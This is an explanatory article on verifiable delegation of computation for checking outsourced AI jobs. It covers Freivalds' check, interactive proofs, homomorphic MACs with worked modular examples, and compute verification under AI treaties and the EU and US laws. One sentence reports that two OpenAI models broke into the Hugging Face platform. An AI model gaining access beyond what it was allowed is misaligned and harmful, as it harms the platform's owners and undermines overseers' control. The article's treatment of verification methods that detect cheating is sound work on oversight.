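# Verifiable delegation of computation for checking outsourced AI training and inference

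## What it means to check a computation without redoing it

Verifiable delegation of computation, or verifiable computing, is the study of how a client can send a job to a machine it does not control and still be sure of the answer. Its methods let the client check the answer with much less computation than the job itself takes. This matters because a client able to run the job again would have had little reason to send it away. In most of these methods, the server does some extra work to produce evidence, which it returns with the result for the client to test.

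The owner of a server can profit by doing less work than promised. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), by its authors' account the first system of this kind for neural networks, describes a "lazy" cloud provider that runs a simpler model than the one the client asked for. It also covers malware that alters results on the way back, for instance to let the wrong person past a face recognition check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds cases from current services. A provider may quantise a model more heavily than advertised, storing its numbers at lower precision. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data may skip some of the data, and the operator of a training pipeline may leave out steps it declared. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model but bills them all at the advertised model's price. *Which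 Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) covers a provider that serves the right model but with 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones.

There is some evidence that providers substitute one model for another, though it comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which guesses a model's identity statistically from its answers to chosen prompts. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprint test can be wrong, and a mismatch does not establish that anyone meant to deceive. These figures are also not evidence about the large cloud companies.

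Wrong answers can also come from honest servers, through misconfiguration, corrupted storage or faulty hardware. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg argue that the usual remedies each rely on a questionable assumption. Running the job on several machines works if their failures are independent, but cloud machines often share hardware and software. Rechecking a small sample of answers works only if errors are fairly common. Trusted hardware requires the client to trust its manufacturer. A proof of correctness needs few assumptions about what might go wrong, because the client specifies the right behaviour and rejects everything else.

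### Prover, verifier and what each of them pays

The standard model has two parties, a verifier and a prover. The verifier, usually the client but possibly an auditor, wants assurance about a computation it did not run. The prover is the untrusted server. Both know a function f and an input x (or at least a short fingerprint of x). The prover sends back a value y and evidence that y = f(x), which the verifier accepts or rejects.

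A scheme has completeness if the verifier accepts whenever y is right and the prover followed the rules. Its soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false result, whatever the prover tries. That probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, so it requires no assumption about the server's honesty. If the error is 1/2, twenty independent repetitions bring it below one in a million. Some schemes remain sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. Others, called arguments, are sound only as long as the prover cannot solve some cryptographic problem. In either case the guarantee covers only the function that the two sides agreed on, so a bad model still passes if it is run correctly.

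Verification schemes also differ in who can check the evidence. In secret-key verification, the verifier holds a secret, and a prover that learned it could forge evidence. Homomorphic MACs, authentication schemes whose tags the server can combine as it computes, work this way. In public verification, anyone can check the proof, so a client can pass it on to a customer or a court. A record of a live question-and-answer session with the prover would not convince them, because a third party cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance.

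Whether a scheme is useful depends on the verifier's time, the prover's overhead and the size of the proof, all of which can vary widely. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes about 13 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and whose proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, quote figures for Anthropic's FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model. Proving the computation of a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds, and verifying the proof takes about 21 seconds, which is too slow to check a long conversation as it happens.

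### Freivalds' check

The simplest example needs no evidence from the prover. Suppose a client sends two n × n matrices A and B to a server, which returns a matrix C and claims that AB = C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test this claim without multiplying A and B. The client picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if A(Br) = Cr.

The saving comes from the order of the brackets. With n = 1,000, the schoolbook method for AB computes a million entries with 1,000 multiplications each, or a billion multiplications and about as many additions. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, or one million. The check does that three times, so it needs at most three million multiplications, over 300 times fewer than the full product.

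Suppose a client asks a server to multiply A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the client picks r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so the client rejects C. If it picks r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), and the client misses the error because the zero multiplies the column of C that contains it. Two of the four possible vectors with entries 0 or 1 expose this error.

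*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why the soundness error, the probability that a wrong answer passes a round, is at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row j and column k. If we hold every other entry of r fixed, switching the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two settings can make it zero. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the number needed to compute the full product.

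The client must pick r after the server has fixed C. A server that knew r in advance could put its errors in the entries of C that r multiplies by zero. Most of the later protocols also require the server to fix its answer before it sees the client's random choices.

Freivalds' check is attractive for AI, where matrix products make up most of the computation, because it adds no work for the prover and has no proof to send. But the verifier needs the matrices, and a company that keeps its model's weights secret will not hand them over. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that stops the company from changing them later, does not by itself let an auditor compute products with them.

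Freivalds' check also saves nothing when one factor is a single vector, and a language model that writes one token at a time for one user mostly multiplies matrices by vectors. Merbaum and colleagues explain that testing Mx = y this way requires computing a random combination of the rows of M, which takes as much work as computing Mx. They instead prepare an encoded copy of M once, so that any error in y spreads over many positions and a later check needs to look at only a few of them. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, this reduced the client's work per product from 135 to about 7 milliseconds. In this approach, called amortised verification, each check takes little work, but only after a one-off preparation that takes at least as much work as computing the function itself.

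### Circuits, degree and random points

Checking computations other than matrix products starts with rewriting them as polynomials over a finite field. Here, a finite field is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Results always stay below p and never need rounding, so a verifier can test whether two values are exactly equal. In floating-point arithmetic, A(Br) and Cr might differ in their last digits even when the server is honest.

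An arithmetic circuit is a computation written only as additions and multiplications in such a field. Its inputs feed a first layer of operations, whose outputs feed the next layer, and so on to the result. Every such circuit computes a polynomial in its inputs. The degree of that polynomial is the largest number of input variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. For example, 3x²y + 5y² has degree 3 because its first term multiplies two x's and a y. Adding two polynomials never gives a degree above the higher of their two degrees. Multiplying them adds their degrees, so squaring an input ten times in a row gives a polynomial of degree 1,024.

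Most work in this area relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d, over a finite field with p elements, agree on at most a d/p fraction of all points. With one variable, this is true because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots among the p points. The same bound holds for any number of variables and is called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

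This fact lets a verifier compare two very large polynomials at a single random point, because if the server's polynomial differs from the correct one anywhere, the two differ almost everywhere. Ghodsi and colleagues used a field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, where two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at a random point with probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Freivalds' check is the case d = 1, since each entry of Dr is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of r. If the client draws those entries from the whole field instead of just 0 and 1, the error probability drops from 1/2 to 1/p and one round is enough.

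The bound weakens as d approaches p, and once d reaches p it gives no protection. For example, with p = 7, the polynomials x⁷ and x are different but agree at all seven points. The degree of the client's job when written as a circuit therefore matters a great deal.

### Where the methods came from

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, imagined a Solver, which competes on the open market, and a Checker, a tiny device that is the only part anyone has to trust. They proved that the Solver can rewrite the record of any computation in a slightly longer form, which the Checker can test by reading it in a few random places. The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length. In their setting, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". The method is harder to use over a network, because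 the Checker must either hold the entire record or have some guarantee that the Solver cannot alter it once checking begins.

Interactive proofs, in which the verifier puts a series of random questions to the prover, avoid that problem, but in the versions known before 2008 even an honest prover needed an impractical amount of computation. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a protocol in which the prover can be an ordinary efficient machine. For a circuit of size S and depth d (here the number of layers) on an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's is n times a polynomial in d and log S. The verifier therefore saves a lot of work when the circuit is wide and shallow, and less as the number of layers grows. The circuit also needs a regular enough structure for the verifier to work from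 a short description of it. The protocol checks the circuit one layer at a time using a technique called sum-check, and several of today's systems for neural networks are based on it.

*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) formally defined verifiable computation and removed the need for repeated exchanges between client and server. The client prepares once, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. It then sends an input, receives a result with a proof, and checks it in time proportional to the length of the output. The server never learns the input or the result. The construction relied on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, and Walfish and Blumberg judged that it required too much computation to be practical. They were more hopeful about other approaches. Naive versions of some older proofs would have taken thousands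 of years to generate and check, but engineers had by then reported trillion-fold speed-ups.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. A basic layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The transformers behind current language models add a few more operations. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, which takes a square root and a division. Attention lets each token use information from the ones before it. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token by matrix products, then multiplies each query by the earlier keys to get scores. Softmax turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and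 dividing by the total, and the network uses these weights to average the values. The matrix products are most of the work, and Merbaum and colleagues find that the remaining operations take little enough computation for the client to do them itself. The matrix products are also the only part that consists entirely of additions and multiplications.

Training runs the same network and then adjusts it. After the forward pass, the computer measures how far the output is from the target. The backward pass then calculates, from the last layer to the first, how much each weight contributed to the error, mostly through more matrix products that reuse values from the forward pass. The weight update adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats with new data, often many thousands of times. These calculations normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step.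 *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) lists the mismatch between this approximate arithmetic and exact finite fields as one of two main obstacles to verifiable machine learning, along with the prover's overhead.

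## What has to be shown about an AI job in the cloud

Verifiable computing checks statements of the form y = f(x), so anyone applying it to an AI job must first specify f, x and y. For one answer from a language model, f is the network with a particular set of weights, x is the prompt and y is the answer. If the model picks its words partly at random, x must also include the random numbers, because otherwise many different answers would count as correct. For a training run, f is the training program with all its settings, and y is the final weights. The input x consists of the starting weights, the random seed and the data in the order the program reads it. A declared job is a workload that its operator or customer has reported in this way, with commitments that fix the code, the data and the result.

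Suppose a developer rents 30,000 AI chips for 90 days and declares one training run. An outsider may want assurance of any of three claims:

- Correctness: the declared job produced the declared result.
- Compliance: the declared job obeys a rule, such as a limit on training compute, a requirement to use an approved model or a duty to run certain evaluations.
- No undeclared work: nothing else of consequence ran.

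A proof that y = f(x) establishes correctness and often provides most of what the verifier needs to check compliance. A verifier who knows that the declaration is accurate can calculate the number of operations in a training run from the model's architecture and the amount of data. To check that a service uses an approved model, the verifier can compare a commitment to the weights in use with the one on the approved list. An evaluation is a separate job, with the model under test as part of x and the score as y, so it needs its own proof. The verifier must also check that the tested model is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models. A proof of computation cannot show whether a test measures the right danger, which is a scientific question.

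The verifier learns nothing about undeclared work from the same proof. It is just as valid if the developer used 20,000 chips for the declared run and trained a second model on the other 10,000.

Undeclared work can also make a claim of compliance false. Suppose the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10²⁵ without declaring it, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The verifier can catch this by comparing the deployed weights with the declared final weights, because further training changes them. Training done before the declared run is harder to catch, because the developer can present the resulting weights as the starting weights. To rule this out, the verifier needs to know that the starting weights were generated from an agreed random seed.

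### The four subgoals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what a complete check would involve. In their framework, organisations that own or use large AI clusters must confidentially declare what they own and how they use it. The verifier then has four subgoals:

- Subgoal 1.A: verify that the declarations are accurate, so that the prover really did the training, inference or non-AI work it declared.
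- Subgoal 1.B: taking the declarations as accurate, verify that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
- Subgoal 2.A: verify that declared clusters had no large-scale uses missing from the declarations.
- Subgoal 2.B: verify that there are no undeclared large-scale clusters capable of violations, whether inside known AI data centres or elsewhere.

Subgoal 1.A corresponds to correctness and 1.B to compliance. They are separate because a developer can break a rule without lying, for example by declaring a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences and hoping nobody notices. Subgoals 2.A and 2.B both address the claim that there was no undeclared work, but they cover different places where it might have happened. Subgoal 1.A also covers non-AI work because a developer could otherwise declare a secret training run as a weather simulation.

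"Large-scale" here means the amount of computing that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Baker and colleagues chose this limit partly to keep inspectors away from small clusters and consumer hardware. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a few chips, below this limit.

If all four subgoals hold, it follows that every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules. But a developer with something to hide will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely. If the verifier would catch a violation with probability 95% under 1.A, 90% under 1.B and 2.A, but only 20% under 2.B, the whole regime catches a careful cheat about 20% of the time. A perfect proof of correctness would raise the 95% to 100% and leave the 20% where it was. (This ignores small violations spread over several subgoals, which could be easier or harder to detect.)

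Many verifiers need only some of this. For example, a company that wants to check whether it got the model it paid for needs subgoal 1.A for inference, but doesn't need to know what the provider's other chips were doing.

### How the roles change

Whether a secret-key scheme can work depends on who knows the function and who has the data. In a homomorphic MAC, someone with the key must first give each input a tag, a short piece of authentication data, and the prover must never learn the key. The scheme therefore needs a person or device that the verifier trusts, that is allowed to see the data, and that will keep the key from the prover.

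A customer that rents machines to run its own program meets these conditions without help. For example, a hospital that sends its records to a cloud company for analysis knows f and supplies x. It can keep the key and tag the records before uploading them.

Verification is harder when the customer buys answers from the provider's own model. The customer supplies the prompt, but the weights are also an input, and the customer cannot tag weights it never sees. An auditor trusted by both sides could tag them instead. The auditor would then have to check every answer itself or share the key with the customers. If one customer leaked the key to the provider, the provider could forge results for all the others.

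A regulator checking a developer doesn't know the function or the inputs, both of which the developer wants to keep secret. The regulator can hold a key but has no data to tag, while the developer has the data but must not have the key because it is the prover. A neutral device could solve this by holding the key and tagging data as they enter the data centre. Baker and colleagues describe something similar, a cluster whose security both sides can confirm, which takes in a lot of information and releases very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart would use this kind of data centre to re-run parts of declared jobs, though they call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

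Public verification avoids the problem of the key. The developer commits to its code, data and weights, and sends a proof that anyone can check against the commitments. To protect the developer's secrets, the proof should be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals only that the claim is true.

A treaty partner has the same problem as a regulator, but with fewer powers and a stronger opponent. Scher and Thiergart consider a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, where a government with large resources might cheat. A treaty partner cannot fine a foreign company for withholding documents, though Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty partner also has the most to check, since an agreement to limit AI development means little unless all four subgoals are met.

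In the last case, a cloud provider checks its own customer. The customer is now the prover, even though the job runs on the verifier's machines. The provider is not allowed to read the job, so it could tag only encrypted files. Those tags would show that the files had not changed, but nothing about their contents. The customer could tag the real data, but its tags can't be trusted because it is the party being checked. A secret-key scheme therefore fails here too, unless a neutral device holds the key. However, the provider knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, which is evidence that a distant regulator lacks.

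### What cloud providers can record and verify

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use this evidence. They compare cloud providers to banks, which keep records of their customers and look into suspicious transactions on the state's behalf. They also want providers to secure models against theft and cut off customers who break the rules, but only the record-keeping and verification roles bear on checking a job.

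As a record keeper, a provider would retain information about its large customers and their use of computing, and give it to the authorities when the law requires. This would take little new effort because providers already collect names, payment details, hardware configurations and hours of use for billing, and monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters running. A regulator could use the records to link a large training run to a real company, or to trace responsibility after an accident.

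A provider acting as a verifier would first identify which of its hardware configurations are large enough to train a frontier model, and measure how known workloads behave on them. When a customer asked for one of these configurations, the provider would confirm the customer's identity and ask them to declare the intended use. It would then check the declaration against its measurements and follow up any unclear cases.

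One such measurement, compute accounting, estimates how much computation a customer has used. Suppose each of the developer's 30,000 chips can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they can do at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a customer who rents them for that long cannot have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ on those machines. In 90 days they can do up to 2.3 × 10²⁶, so a customer with a 90-day rental might have trained one model above the threshold or ten models well below it.

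To tell these apart, the provider has to classify the workload from its outward signs. In large-scale training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. They doubt this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

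These methods are also weaker against a customer who is trying to evade them. Billing data are very hard to falsify, but a customer can alter a job's power use or network traffic if it accepts slower training. The customer can also split a run between several providers, as money launderers split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit.

Heim and colleagues found that, without seeing a customer's code and data, providers could not verify which model the customer ran, what data it trained on or whether it carried out a particular evaluation. A provider can put an upper limit on the work done on its own machines, which helps with subgoal 2.A, but it cannot establish that the work was done correctly. Some leading developers also own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so the provider is not always independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues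 would apply the rules to internal use as well, but a company checking itself gives outsiders much weaker evidence than a separate provider would.

### Thresholds and reporting duties in late 2026

Heim and colleagues built their proposal around Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The compute thresholds that matter now come from the European Union's AI Act and US state laws.

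| Law | Training compute above | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations (presumed) | Notification, evaluations, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
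| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, incident reports | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Safety protocols, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The technical documentation must cover the computing resources and energy used in training, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request it. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. To apply that rule, a regulator needs reliable compute figures for both the original training and the modification,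 which different companies may have run in different places. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

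California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework and reporting their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. New York's definition uses the same figure of 10²⁶, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

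All of these laws start from what developers report about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while letting government bodies verify their claims. In practice, regulators can learn of incidents late. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

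Independent checking is still mostly voluntary in California. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that one state law creates a class of government-approved auditors and another sets up a compulsory register of auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

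### Requirements for a method

These claims, roles and laws lead to seven requirements for any method of checking AI jobs. A customer checking a single answer can do without several of them, but a treaty partner needs nearly all.

1. Scale. The method must work on real models with billions of weights. To check compliance with the American thresholds, it must also handle training runs of around 10²⁶ operations.

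2. Added cost. The verifier must do much less work than the job itself, and the prover's extra work must be affordable. If proving took 100 times as much computation as training, the developer with 30,000 chips would need three million to train and prove its model in roughly the same 90 days.

3. Confidentiality. A developer must be able to prove its claim without revealing its weights, data or code, and a cloud customer must be able to do so without showing its job to the provider.

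4. Tolerance of rounding. Because of floating-point rounding, honest runs on different chips can differ slightly in their results. The method must accept these differences without leaving room for a cheaper model or a skipped step.

5. Checkability by third parties. The evidence should be publicly verifiable, because a regulator that fines a company may have to defend its finding before a judge.

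6. One-off as well as repeated jobs. A provider may run the same model billions of times, which can repay an expensive preparation. A developer carries out a particular training run only once, so amortised verification saves nothing.

7. Coverage of all chips. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier must account for every chip that could have contributed to a large job, including chips that the operator says were idle.

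## Checking outsourced arithmetic with homomorphic MACs

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the holder of a secret key attaches to data. Someone who changes the data without knowing the key cannot make a matching tag, so a client can store tagged files on a server and later check that they came back intact. This stops working once the server computes with the data, because the client has no tag for the result. For example, a company that tagged a million salaries has no tag for their average.

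With a homomorphic MAC, the server applies the function to the tags as well as to the data, without knowing the key. It returns the result with a tag that the client can check without keeping the data. *Fully Homomorphic Message Authenticators* (Gennaro and Wichs, 2012) defines the idea and shows that it can work for any computation. Its construction uses fully homomorphic encryption, which is slow. *Practical Homomorphic MACs for Arithmetic Circuits* (Catalano and Fiore, 2015, revised from a 2013 conference paper) describes a much faster scheme for additions and multiplications, in which the tag on each input describes a straight line.

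### Tags as straight lines

The client chooses a large prime p and keeps secret a random number α between 1 and p − 1 and the key K of a pseudorandom function F. A label L gives the place of a value in the data, such as "patient 12, heart rate, 9:00". With K, the client can use F to turn any label into a number modulo p and can recompute that number later. The number looks random to anyone without K.

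To tag a value m with label L, the client finds the line y(x) = m + sx that passes through two points:

- y(0) = m
- y(α) = F_K(L)

Only one line does this, and its slope is s = (F_K(L) − m)/α modulo p. The client sends m and s to the server and can then delete both.

Suppose p = 97 and α = 5, and the client wants to store the values 3 and 4, whose labels give the pseudorandom numbers 20 and 31. The slope of the first line is (20 − 3)/5. Since 5 × 39 = 195 ≡ 1 (mod 97), dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 39, and 17 × 39 = 663 ≡ 81 (mod 97). The first tag is therefore the line 3 + 81x. The same calculation for the second value gives the tag 4 + 83x.

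If the client asks for the product of the two values, the server multiplies the lines:

(3 + 81x)(4 + 83x) = 12 + 573x + 6,723x² = 12 + 88x + 30x²

The client then checks this polynomial at two points. At x = 0 it equals 12, which must match the result the server claims. At x = 5 it equals 12 + 440 + 750 = 1,202, which is 38 modulo 97. The client recomputes 20 and 31 from the labels and multiplies them to get 620, which is also 38 modulo 97. The two values match, so the client accepts 12.

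The check works because adding or multiplying polynomials also adds or multiplies their values at any given point. For example, the two lines equal 20 and 31 at x = 5, and their sum, 7 + 67x, equals 51 there. So if the server runs any arithmetic circuit f on the lines, it gets a polynomial y for which y(0) is f of the real values and y(α) is f of the pseudorandom ones.

The labels stop the server from using a genuine tag in the wrong place. If the server squared the second line instead of multiplying the two lines, it would get a valid tag for 16. But that polynomial equals 31² = 88 at x = 5, and the client expects 38.

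A client must never use the same label for two different values. If it replaced the 3 with an 8 and kept the label, the new line, 8 + 80x, would meet the old one at x = α. The server could then solve 3 + 81x = 8 + 80x and learn that α = 5. The client therefore needs a fresh label to update a stored value, for instance one with a version number.

### Why a forger fails

If the server tries to make the client accept 13 instead of 12, it needs a polynomial that equals 13 at x = 0 and 38 at x = α, but it knows neither α nor the 38. The tags don't help it find α. The slope 81 fits α = 5 with the pseudorandom number 20, but it also fits every other possible α with some pseudorandom number. All 96 possible values of α are therefore equally likely to the server.

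The difference between any forged polynomial the server sends and the correct one equals 1 at x = 0, so it is not the zero polynomial. It has degree at most 2 and therefore at most two roots. The client accepts the forgery only if α is one of those roots.

The server's best attack is to guess two values of α. If it guesses 10 and 20, it can send 13 + 83x + 14x², which agrees with the honest polynomial at exactly those two points. But α is 5, where this polynomial equals 2 instead of 38, so the client rejects it. Such a guess succeeds with probability 2/96, or about 2%. A server that knew α = 5 could send 13 + 49x + 30x², which would pass.

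For a function of degree d, a server that makes Q attempts to fool the client succeeds with probability at most dQ/(p − 1), plus its chance of telling the pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones. Each rejection rules out at most d values of α, so the client can safely tell the server which answers it rejected. With a 128-bit p and a function of degree 2, a server that makes a billion attempts has less than one chance in 10²⁸ of fooling the client.

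### The cost of multiplication

Tags get longer when they are multiplied, but not when they are added. A tag that is a polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and the server has to send all of them. After ten successive squarings, the tag has 1,025 coefficients, or about 16 kilobytes if p has 128 bits. Forty squarings would produce a tag of more than 17 terabytes.

Catalano and Fiore's second scheme keeps the tag short by using a group, a set whose elements can be multiplied together. Every element is a power of one fixed element g, and working out the exponent x from gˣ is infeasible. The client publishes g^α, g^(α²) and so on up to a maximum degree. The server uses these to combine all the coefficients after the first into a single group element, T. In the example, the exponent is 88 × 5 + 30 × 25, which is 26 modulo 97, so T = g²⁶. The client checks that g¹² × T = g³⁸.

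But the server can no longer multiply this compressed tag by another one, so it can't use the result as an input to a later computation. *Generalizing Homomorphic MACs for Arithmetic Circuits* (Catalano, Fiore and colleagues, 2015) partly achieves both short tags and reusable results. Its method needs graded encodings, which allow a limited number of multiplications on hidden values, and cryptanalysts have since found serious attacks on the leading candidates.

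Both of Catalano and Fiore's schemes still save the client no computation. To check a result, the client has to compute f on the pseudorandom numbers, which takes as many additions and multiplications as computing f on the real data. In the example, it had to multiply 20 by 31 to find the 38. The client does save storage, because it can delete its data and still check results.

### Preparing the check once

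In *Verifiable Delegation of Computation on Outsourced Data*, Backes, Fiore and Reischuk (2013) set out to remove this overhead. They wanted a scheme secure against a dishonest server, in which the client could check results without keeping its data, and in which the time for a check did not grow with the number of inputs. The client also had to be able to add data without a fixed limit and choose its functions after uploading. The last condition matters because a client that knew in advance it only wanted an average could keep a running total itself.

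Their labels have two parts, one for the dataset and one for the position within it. For a heart monitor that takes a reading every minute, the dataset could be the date and the position could be the time of day, so the same 1,440 positions would recur every day.

The pseudorandom function separately turns each position into a pair of numbers (u, v) and each dataset into a pair (a, b), then combines them as r = ua + vb. Suppose two positions have the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 5), and today's dataset has the pair (4, 3). The pseudorandom numbers for today are 2 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 20 and 4 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 31, the same as in the earlier example.

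To prepare for checking products, the client multiplies the two expressions without filling in a and b:

(2a + 4b)(4a + 5b) = 8a² + 26ab + 20b²

The client does this once and keeps the coefficients 8, 26 and 20. Today, with a = 4 and b = 3, the formula gives 128 + 312 + 180 = 620, which is 38 modulo 97, as before. If tomorrow's pair is (6, 1), the formula gives 288 + 156 + 20 = 464, which is 76 modulo 97. The client never has to look at the individual positions again.

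This saves nothing with two inputs, but the formula stays just as short with a million inputs. Any function of degree 2 reduces to a formula in a and b with at most six coefficients, for a², ab, b², a, b and the constant term. Working out the coefficients takes about as long as computing the function. Each later check needs only a few multiplications to evaluate the formula, plus some fixed work on the tag.

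This is amortised verification, which saves work only if the client applies the same function to many datasets. All the inputs to one computation must also come from the same dataset. The client could use one prepared formula to check the variance of each day's heart rates, but to check the correlation between Monday's readings and Tuesday's, it would need to have labelled both days as one dataset.

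The shortcut would be unsafe with the original tags, because it makes the pseudorandom numbers follow a pattern. The numbers for three positions and three datasets form a 3 × 3 table. Every row is a combination of the same two rows, one made of the a's and one made of the b's, so the determinant of the table is zero. The server can write each number as m + sα, where only α is unknown. Setting the determinant to zero then gives a cubic equation for α, so nine tags would let the server narrow α down to at most three candidates.

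### Hiding the slopes in a pairing group

Backes and colleagues prevent this by hiding the slopes. The client sends the group element Y = gˢ instead of s, and the server cannot recover s from it. The server can still add two hidden slopes, because gˢ × gᵗ = gˢ⁺ᵗ. It can also multiply a hidden slope by a number it knows, by raising gˢ to that power. But it can't multiply two hidden slopes together, which it would need to do to multiply two lines.

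The scheme multiplies exponents with a pairing, a function e that takes two elements of the group and returns an element of a second group, so that e(gˢ, gᵗ) = e(g, g)ˢᵗ. The server can compute this without knowing s or t. But the result lies in the second group, where no pairing is available, so the server cannot pair it again. The scheme therefore handles only functions of degree at most 2.

To multiply a value m₁ with tag Y₁ by a value m₂ with tag Y₂, the server computes three things:

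- m = m₁m₂
- Y = Y₁^m₂ × Y₂^m₁
- Z = e(Y₁, Y₂)

In the example, m is 12, Y is g⁸⁸ and Z is e(g, g)³⁰. They contain the three coefficients of 12 + 88x + 30x², with the last two hidden in exponents. To add several products, the server adds the m's, multiplies the Y's together and multiplies the Z's together, so the proof for a sum of a million products still has three parts.

The client evaluates its prepared formula to get f(r), the function applied to the pseudorandom numbers, and accepts if

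e(g, g)^f(r) = e(g, g)^m × e(Y, g)^α × Z^(α²)

Comparing the exponents on the two sides gives the same test as before: 38 = 12 + 88 × 5 + 30 × 25, modulo 97.

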